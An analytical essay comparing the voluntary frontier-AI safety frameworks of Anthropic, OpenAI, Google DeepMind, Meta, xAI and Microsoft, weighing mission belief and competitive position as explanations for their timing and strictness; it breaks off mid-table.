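# What differences among frontier AI developers reveal about why they adopted voluntary safety frameworks

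## The six companies, their safety frameworks and the three explanations

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Six such companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, have each published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess severe risks from its models and respond when they appear. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm from causes such as AI-aided biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. No law required Anthropic to release the first framework in September 2023.

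The same companies have been less forthcoming about present-harm rules, meaning laws or liability claims about harm already occurring. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Other claims concern copyright, such as the New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles. The laws include a 2024 Colorado act that gave developers a duty of care to protect people from discrimination when their systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 obliges online platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a victim's request.

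The six companies have contested many rules of this sort, but they differed in which rules they contested and how hard. They also published their frameworks at different times and bound themselves more or less tightly. Comparing what each company did with what set it apart from the others can help show why they adopted frameworks.

### The companies

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Amazon and Google are among its large investors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of its directors. Anthropic makes the Claude models and earns most of its money by selling them to businesses and software developers.

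OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In October 2025, it restructured its business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. OpenAI earns most of its income from ChatGPT subscriptions and from selling access to its models.

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another in-house laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, but Google's listed parent, Alphabet, still gets most of its revenue from advertising.

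Meta is a listed company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns almost all its revenue from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded it as Facebook in 2004 and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. In AI, Meta became known for Llama, a family of models whose weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) anyone could download.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It took over his social network X in 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in early 2026. xAI's main AI product is the chatbot Grok, which earns revenue from subscriptions and developer fees, while X sells advertising.

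Microsoft, founded in 1975 and listed on the stock market, earns its money from business software, Windows and its Azure cloud service. It is the least typical frontier developer of the six because its Copilot assistants have relied heavily on OpenAI's models, although it also trains some of its own.

### What a safety framework contains

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with such frameworks by November 2025, more than half of which had announced theirs that year. The frameworks closely resemble one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and identified nine recurring parts. The table shows which of the six companies include each part.

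| Part | What it covers | Included by |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Stated levels of dangerous ability that are meant to trigger stronger safeguards | All six |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | All six |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on who can use a released model and for what | All six |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | All six |
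| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building a model | All except xAI |
| Capability elicitation | Tests that draw out the most a model can do | All except xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often tests take place | All except xAI |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside or outside the company | All six |
| Policy updates | How the company will revise the document | All six |

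Apart from xAI, the companies are indistinguishable on this count, so a checklist cannot rank them, but their frameworks are worded differently. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", while Microsoft sorts models into four risk levels by qualitative description, which it defends as leaving it flexibility. The companies also measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI's lower biological threshold is whether a model helps novices beyond what the tools of 2021 could. Meta's is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is hard to meet once rival models can do the same thing.

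Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from April of that year, shows most clearly how a threshold leads to a response. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "CBRN uplift level 1", applies to a model that, in scenarios Google has worked out in advance, gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The additional harm is relative to a world without generative AI. Google tests each new frontier model against this level before first releasing it to outside users. It also sets an alert threshold, so that staff can prepare if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.

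If a model does reach it, Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for the weights. This level builds on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and adds defences against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google does not recommend a higher level because, it argues, the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. Google's teams also build safeguards against misuse, try to break them, and assess the remaining risk. Before the model goes to outside users, an internal governance body must accept the teams' safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's October 2026 model, has separate sections for this assessment and for testing by independent outsiders.

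Google has ways around these requirements. It needs the safeguards against misuse only for external release, so it can keep developing the model or use it internally without them. It can accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. In judging whether a release is safe enough, it can also consider the models competitors have already released. Google reasons that if those models are as capable and are poorly protected, its own release probably adds little risk. This is a respectable argument about marginal harm, but a company afraid of losing ground would also want it in the text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, also addresses competition, in an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

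In its *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Models at the High level need those safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. In September 2026, Astra became the first model to reach Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can still release models rated Critical, and in November it gave a second one to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

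The most demanding commitment in a framework is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not in place. Anthropic's first policy had one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how the company tied rising capability levels to required protections and promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

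Safety frameworks can also cover harms that are not catastrophic. METR's comparison includes two companies outside the six, Cohere and NVIDIA, whose frameworks cover unlawful discrimination. Cohere's also covers child sexual exploitation. Neither subject appears among the threats that METR lists for the six. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will handle that risk through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. So the six chose which harms to set thresholds for and which to leave to other policies or the law.

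These documents are hard to compare because they change often and have become less voluntary. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting its own. Any statement about how strict a company is therefore needs a date. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to defining measurable tiers of risk. All six companies had published frameworks by the time California acted, so the first versions are still evidence of what the companies chose to do. But GovAI notes that the early frameworks were a foundation for those rules, and a company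 that saw regulation coming might have written its own policy in the hope of shaping the rules.

### Three explanations and three outcomes

The first explanation, mission belief, is that a company adopted its framework because its leaders and staff think advanced AI could be catastrophic. The second, competitive position, is that the framework reflects the company's technical lead, customers and rivals. The third, regulatory exposure, is that the company's conduct reflects how much it stands to lose from laws, regulators and lawsuits. All three could apply to the same company, so the realistic question is which explains the most variation among companies.

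There are three outcomes to explain. The first is when each company first published a framework, not when it promised to. The second is strictness, or how much the framework binds the company. A strict framework has specific thresholds, required responses, independent checks and little room for discretion. The third is resistance to present-harm rules, which is hard to measure. Almost any company will defend itself when sued, so a court defence is weaker evidence of hostility to regulation than a campaign against a bill. Silence is also ambiguous, because a company with no product for teenagers has little reason to fight a law on teenagers' chatbots.

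### How differences can test a motive

Only a factor that was stronger at some of the six companies than at others can explain why they differ. All six signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That pledge may well have led to several of the frameworks, but it cannot explain why Anthropic published its framework eight months before the summit. General public anxiety about AI cannot explain the differences either, because all six companies faced it.

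The three explanations often predict the same conduct. Anthropic is the obvious example of mission belief, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and it published its framework first. But it also sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to pay for a supplier that looks careful, so competitive position predicts an early framework too. Distinguishing between the explanations therefore requires a company or event for which two of them predict different conduct.

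xAI comes closer to being one. Musk had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful systems. If a leader's belief were enough, his company's framework should have been early and strict. As a newcomer with established rivals to catch, however, xAI had a commercial reason to avoid constraints, and the three parts missing from its framework in METR's count, including any condition for halting development, fit that reading better. The case still leaves a defence open to mission belief, because Musk's views may not be those of his staff, or may have changed once he had a laboratory of his own.

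Belief is also the explanation most prone to circular reasoning. It would be circular to say that Anthropic published first because it cared most, and then to cite the early framework as proof of how much it cared. The explanation could never fail, because companies would count as believers or cynics according to how strict their frameworks were. Evidence of belief has to come from outside the frameworks, from what founders said and did before they had a product to sell, whom they hired, and how much control they gave up in the company's legal structure. Earlier statements are stronger evidence than later ones, because a company that sells AI can profit from describing it as immensely powerful.

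The other two explanations also need evidence that is separate from the behavior they are meant to explain. Revenue, customers and the relative performance of its models can establish a company's competitive position without reference to its safety policy. The evidence for its regulatory exposure is the number and age of its users, the lawsuits against it and the regulators with power over it. Its lobbying cannot be used as evidence of exposure, because lobbying is part of what the explanation is supposed to account for.

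Six companies is still a small sample. John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the classic way to infer a cause by comparing cases, requires two cases that are alike in every respect but one, and no two of these companies come close to that. The companies also aren't independent of one another. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Google has invested in Anthropic, and Google's framework lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the material that informed it. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, meaning that when one group has borrowed a custom from another, the two groups don't count as separate evidence for what causes the custom. A company that published in 2025 may have been responding to its beliefs, its market or its lawyers, or it may have published simply because it had several finished examples to copy.

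## Mission belief: the case that convinced companies act first

The case for mission belief is strongest for Anthropic because it had no finished framework to copy in September 2023. Six months earlier, its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had given the founders' reasons for starting the company. It said AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, "but we aren't confident it will go well". It also said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably, and that people supervising a system smarter than themselves would be like chess novices trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress could also start races in which companies or countries deployed systems they had no good reason to trust.

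People who believe this could decline to build the technology. Anthropic answers that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers need frontier models to study them. But a company that builds frontier models has joined the race it is worried about, and it can expect investors, customers and rivals to push it to release models too soon. It therefore has a reason to restrict itself early, before much money is at stake, and publicly, so that outsiders will notice if it breaks its word. Anthropic's essay set out such a plan before the White House obtained its first voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July 2023. The company intended to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate the models.

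OpenAI had made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. It declared that its primary duty was to humanity, and worried that the final stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This clause would have required OpenAI to help a rival win, whereas a safety framework may require a company to wait. OpenAI also capped its investors' returns, and explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might have an incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

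In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the founders never discussed their own incentives to go faster, or those of their funders and employees. This is a real gap in the essay, but it weakens the mission-belief explanation less, because a company without such incentives would have no need to bind itself.

### The 2023 statements

Two public statements from 2023 help show who held these beliefs before any framework existed. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter calling for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Governments were to impose the halt if the laboratories would not. Musk signed the letter (Perrigo, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, 2023), and so did three DeepMind researchers,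 according to The Decoder. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, did not.

All three signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that May. Its single sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", placing that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other signatories included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and a senior vice president of Google, James Manyika. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers pointed out that no Meta executives had signed.

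Neither signature is strong evidence of belief. An executive could sign the extinction statement and continue training models. The proposed pause would have required a real sacrifice from the leading laboratories, but not from Musk. He incorporated xAI that same month, and a freeze on anything beyond GPT-4 would have given him time to catch up with his rivals. A refusal may be more informative. Signing the extinction statement required no sacrifice, so the absence of Meta's executives suggests that they disagreed with it, or at least did not want the public to think they agreed.

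### Evidence that costs something

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has called warnings of catastrophe "distraction tactics". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that he suspects large companies of exaggerating the danger to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors. To answer him, a company needs evidence that an insincere company would not have produced, either because it required too great a sacrifice or because there was no reason to produce it at the time.

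Some early statements meet the second condition. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI company of his own. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". By 2025 he had softened, writing that the transition would feel "impressive but manageable".

Anthropic's handling of its first model is better evidence, because it involved a sacrifice. By its own account, the company trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and kept it for safety research. If that is right, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot when nobody had asked it to. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. This timing is consistent with a sincere wish not to speed up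 the race, but it also suggests that Anthropic's restraint depended from the start on what its rivals were doing.

The founders also gave up some control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a growing share of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* traces the trust to investment documents from 2021, two years before the framework. The trust is meant to deal with extreme events, for example by making sure leaders have a reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic does not expect it to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, as a director.

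Commentators disagree about how much the founders gave up. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust, and Anthropic acknowledges that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes a plan to give a body run by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, though not on the trust's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The arrangement therefore does more to protect the founders from outside investors than to protect the public from the founders, but it is still a larger concession than Google, Meta or Microsoft has made.

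The same filing is some evidence against the idea that talk of danger is a sales technique. A prospectus exists to sell shares, so a company using fear as marketing should use plenty of it there. Anthropic's does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but Mowshowitz found the references to existential risk brief and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers may be responsible for the tone, and a document from 2026 is limited evidence of motives in 2023.

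OpenAI's structure is harder to interpret. Its nonprofit board had enough power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. In December 2024, the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, then backed down the following May under outside pressure. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, and one of its committees oversees safety and security across the company. Because OpenAI tried to end that control, its survival is poor evidence of what the company's leaders believe now. They have also abandoned some early promises. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety, and Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it instead.

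### How the six companies rate

The table shows the signatures and governance structures alongside the Future of Life Institute's count of technical research relevant to extreme risks published from January 2023 to May 2026. The institute campaigns on this subject, so its counts are more useful here than its opinions, though even the counts favor companies with more researchers.

| Company | Signed the extinction statement | Body with power over the business | Safety research outputs | Mission belief |
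|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive, president and two other co-founders | Trust that elects most directors | 46 | High |
| OpenAI | Chief executive, chief scientist and chief technology officer | Nonprofit foundation | 28 | High at first, weaker since |
| Google DeepMind | Chief executive, chief operating officer and co-founder Shane Legg | None | 40 | High in the laboratory, low at Google |
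| Microsoft | Chief technology officer and chief scientific officer | None | Not counted | Fairly low, on thin evidence |
| xAI | Two co-founders, but not Musk | None | 0 | High for Musk, low for the company |
| Meta | No executives | None | 9 | Low |

Google DeepMind's rating is split because Hassabis does not run Google. He has compared AI to nuclear energy, which can do good but could also be "terribly destructive". DeepMind also produced 13 of the counted research outputs in 2023, more than any other company. Yet Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". If belief explains Google's conduct, its framework should have come early, because worried researchers can draft one. It should also be fairly loose, because anything that might delay a product needs the parent company's consent.

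At Meta, Zuckerberg's opinion matters most, because he holds a majority of shareholder votes. In 2024, he accepted that worrying about bioweapons made sense but described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the wider alarm a "moral panic". Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, had written about AI-aided bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. But he joined in mid-2025, after Meta had published its first framework, so his beliefs cannot explain the decision to publish it.

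Microsoft is hard to rate because the index leaves it out. Scott's and Horvitz's signatures show concern among its senior technical staff, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, is not among the statement's prominent signatories. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, but he was running Inflection then and joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI business.

There is also a little evidence about employees. In October 2025, an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute found that six current employees at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed, but none at Meta or xAI. No corporate leader at any of these five companies in the index signed. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the ratings, and they show that some employees went further than their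 companies' leaders.

### What belief predicts

If mission belief explains the frameworks, Anthropic should publish first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then Microsoft, with Meta last. xAI's place depends on whether Musk's belief or the company's counts. Companies that publish earlier should generally have stricter frameworks, except that Google's should be looser than its timing suggests.

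Companies that believe in their mission should also keep their promises when doing so is expensive. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In the same article, Cornell professor Sarah Kreps said the real test comes when public benefit conflicts with profit. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its models, although that dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not the risks its framework covers.

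The prediction about costs has a weakness, because a company that believes in its mission can also have a principled reason to break a promise. If Anthropic thinks its rivals are less careful, it may conclude that pausing alone would only give them the lead, and its 2026 policy rewrite can be defended on those grounds. A company that had stopped caring about safety could use the same defence. One way to tell the two apart is to look at whether the company supports laws that bind every developer. A company that believes in its mission but won't pause alone should welcome a law that makes its rivals pause too, while one using its rivals as an excuse would have no reason to want it.

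### Why belief predicts little about present harms

A company's fear of human extinction does not determine how it will handle copyright or teenagers' use of chatbots. To cover those issues, the mission-belief explanation needs a further assumption, and two are plausible.

The first view is that people who worry about catastrophe worry about harm in general. If so, a company worried about catastrophe should accept rules on present harms more readily than its rivals. The pause letter fits this view, since it raised propaganda and job losses alongside loss of control, and called for "liability for AI-caused harm". Anthropic's 2023 essay also described bias, toxicity and dishonesty as problems that would grow as systems became more powerful, and that might resemble the problems of human-level AI.

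The second assumption is that catastrophe matters so much more than anything else that present harms barely count. A company that believes this, and believes it is more careful than its competitors, should resist any rule that slows it down or takes its staff away from work on preventing catastrophe.

Unless we choose between these assumptions, mission belief can explain both support for a chatbot bill and opposition to it. If Anthropic is concerned about harm in general, we would expect it to be the most accommodating of the six companies and Meta the least. If Anthropic ranks catastrophe above everything else, we would expect it to be no more accommodating than the others, and to fight hardest against rules that would take up the most of its time.

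Zuckerberg said in 2024 that "we focus more on the types of risks that we see today". If he meant it, Meta should be more supportive of rules on present harms than companies preoccupied with extinction are.

### xAI as a discriminating case

xAI is a discriminating case because Musk's alarm and his company's commercial interest pointed in opposite directions. At Google, a worried executive may lack the power to act, which gives mission belief an excuse for a loose framework. That excuse is not available at xAI, because Musk ran the company himself.

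xAI's choices about its legal structure and staff do not suggest that his alarm shaped the company. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of helping society and the environment, but gave up that status in May 2024, the same month it signed the Seoul commitments. It continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

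Musk could reply that he never asked any company to stop alone. The pause letter called for a public and verifiable halt by "all key actors", and someone who wants that can consistently refuse to restrict himself first. But this reply weakens mission belief as a general explanation. Anthropic's leaders feared the same kind of race and made a commitment without waiting for the others, so alarm about AI cannot by itself explain why one company committed and the other did not.

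## Competitive position: the case that market standing decides

Anthropic and xAI also differed in what they stood to lose and gain from a public commitment. A company with a technical lead can survive delays that would ruin a follower. It may also favor safety standards because they raise its rivals' costs, and a company that sells to businesses may publish a framework to show that it is reliable. These mechanisms can work together, but they don't always predict the same conduct from the same company.

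### What a lead can buy

Safety work takes time because a company has to test a model, build safeguards against whatever the tests reveal, and hold the model back until the safeguards work. A company whose nearest rival is a year behind loses some revenue from a two-month delay but keeps its place in the market. A company with two rivals about to release something better may permanently lose customers from the same delay. We would therefore expect leaders to make stronger promises than followers, and to weaken them when their lead shrinks or the safeguards become more expensive.

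Leads in AI tend to be short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that shrinks this quickly leaves time for only weeks or months of caution.

Anthropic's experience fits this account fairly well. Anthropic says it could implement its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by itself and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that the protections for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. By September 2026, Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Two months later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic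 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

A market leader can absorb a six-week delay, but a company that feared catastrophe might also choose to delay. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will go much further alone. As he reads its prospectus, Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their own successors.

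### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a dominant firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. In predatory pricing, the better-known tactic, a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market, then raises its prices. Raising rivals' costs is safer because the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first and gains even if its rivals survive. One way is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

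Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the market price as given. The dominant firm solves

$$\max_{x,\,a}\; px - C(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = D(p) - S(p,a)$$

where $p$ is the price, $x$ is the firm's output and $a$ is how far it pursues the cost-raising strategy. $C$ is its own cost, $D$ is total demand and $S$ is what the rivals supply. The constraint means that the dominant firm sells whatever demand its rivals leave unmet. As $a$ increases, the rivals' costs go up, they supply less and the price rises. The strategy pays if, at the firm's original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost.

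Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to the leader's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals'. If the rivals cut back and the price rises by $2, the leader earns an extra $1 on every unit after covering its own added cost. The gain is larger when customers will pay the higher price, and it disappears if they can all switch to something else.

Much of the cost of testing an AI model is the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a million, so it weighs more on small developers. The effect of a strict rule on securing model weights would depend instead on how a company releases its models. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers already has reason to protect them from theft, so the rule would add somewhat to its security budget. The same rule would ban models whose weights anyone can download, since those weights cannot be kept secret.

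A voluntary framework, however, imposes costs only on the company that adopts it. To hurt rivals, it has to lead to a law or change what customers expect. Anthropic said it hoped that policies such as its own might become industry standards or inform legislation. Customers' expectations could work the way Salop and Scheffman describe for advertising, where an efficient firm's heavy spending forces less efficient rivals to match it.

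The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place for companies to turn their own practices into a standard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to share safety research and practices, and limited membership to developers of frontier models. Meta and Amazon joined in May 2024. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) warned that collaboration on AI safety might mask an anticompetitive alliance, but called for more of it under government supervision. The Forum cannot impose its practices on outsiders, so it would need governments or large customers to do that.

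### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, found the attack "perplexing".

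The charge persisted into October 2026, when The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy rules would strangle new companies and that freely available models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's main reply is that it tries to spare smaller companies from the rules it proposes. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. It adds that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. According to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the company tries to write proposals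 that slow frontier companies and favor smaller competitors.

This is a good answer as far as startups are concerned, because a company that wanted to crush small competitors would be unlikely to ask for an exemption that protects them. The threshold would even have exempted Anthropic in its early years. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts the company's revenue at $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024.

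Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. The exemption would not help larger rivals or developers who give away highly capable models. Under Salop and Scheffman's model, a leader gains little from burdening its rivals if customers can switch to a free Chinese model. A rule that also covers those free models removes that alternative. A worried safety researcher would recommend the same rule, because giving away a dangerous model does not make it safer.

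Some of Anthropic's later proposals are harder to explain as regulatory capture. One, listed by Common Dreams, is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Such a rule would bind the leading companies first, while trailing companies whose models fell below the threshold could continue. Critics can reply that a leader still benefits if the wait also stops its closest rivals from overtaking it.

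A technical lead alone doesn't make a company welcome regulation, either. In its March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", which Abiri quotes as an example of companies using competition with China to argue against regulation. Google made a similar appeal to global competition in its own submission.

Both sides in this dispute have a stake in it. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that has invested in Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) noted.

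### A framework as a signal

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signalling in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot directly observe an applicant's ability, but they can see a degree. If studying is easier for able people, more of them will find a degree worth the effort, so employers can infer something about ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. A signal works only if people who lack the quality it signals would not find it worth imitating.

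A bank buying access to an AI model cannot easily check whether the model will leak the bank's secrets or help an attacker, so it may look for signs that the developer is careful. Publishing a framework is a weak signal because a careless company can easily do it too. A promise to delay a product is a better one because a careless company would expect to lose more by keeping it. If companies adopt frameworks to signal that they are careful, those with business customers should adopt strict ones early. Once every company has published a similar framework, having one does little to help customers identify the careful developers.

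Some evidence suggests that caution attracts customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Salesforce moved closer to Anthropic because its customers, especially in finance and health care, thought Claude was more secure than competing models. Amodei told him that "businesses value trust and reliability". By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was earning $3.1 billion from developers and companies that build on its models, compared with OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

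But Kahn also found that Claude had won business customers largely because it was better at tasks such as coding. The safety features he describes stop a model from revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or giving weapons instructions. A customer can want these features without caring whether the developer has promised to pause at some future capability threshold. The timing also weakens the case that the framework was a signal to customers, because Anthropic had few of them when it published the framework. The signal would have been meant for customers it hoped to win.

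Recruits may have mattered more in 2023. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees late that year and about 2,300 two years later. AI researchers are scarce and some of them fear the technology, so a public commitment could help a small company hire people whom OpenAI or Google could also pay well. This argument depends on mission belief, though, because the commitment attracts only recruits who care about catastrophe. Investors are a less likely audience. A framework might persuade them that managers are prudent, but a commitment to pause also means the company may hold back its best product.

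Anthropic's "race to the top" argument combines belief in its mission with competition. In a race to the bottom, companies cut safety because their rivals do. Anthropic hoped to reverse this by publicly adopting a policy that other companies would have a reason to match. It claims some success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, since governments were also asking for safety policies before the UK's AI summit in November 2023. If Anthropic's account is right, however, belief in its mission explains the first framework, and competitive pressure explains many of the later ones. Imitation can also lower standards, and GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

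### Where the six companies stood

In 2023, companies often compared their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March. In July, Anthropic reported 78.5% for Claude 2 and Meta reported 68.9% for Llama 2. Google claimed 90% for Gemini Ultra in December, though with a more generous method. The companies ran these tests themselves, so small differences mean little, but when Anthropic published its framework, it was clearly behind OpenAI.

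By July 2024, Meta's largest Llama model had scored 88.6% on the exam, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the results no longer separated the leading companies. A year later, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave xAI's Grok 4 an overall score of 73, ahead of the best OpenAI and Google models at 70. xAI published the final version of its framework the following month.

Kahn describes a newer test, from August 2026, in which models played 70 text games without being told the rules or the goal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all the easiest games, while models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Chinese developers mostly solved 70% to 80% of them. Opus 5 solved 20% of the hardest games, and the others solved less than 5%. This is only one benchmark, and it predates OpenAI's Astra. Kahn gives no results for Meta, xAI or Microsoft, so their 2026 ratings in the table are rougher.

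| Company | Technical standing when it published | Technical standing in late 2026 | Income from selling software or AI to businesses | Reliance on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Near the front, behind OpenAI | At the front | Most of its income | None |
| OpenAI | At the front | At the front | Substantial, alongside consumer subscriptions | Low |
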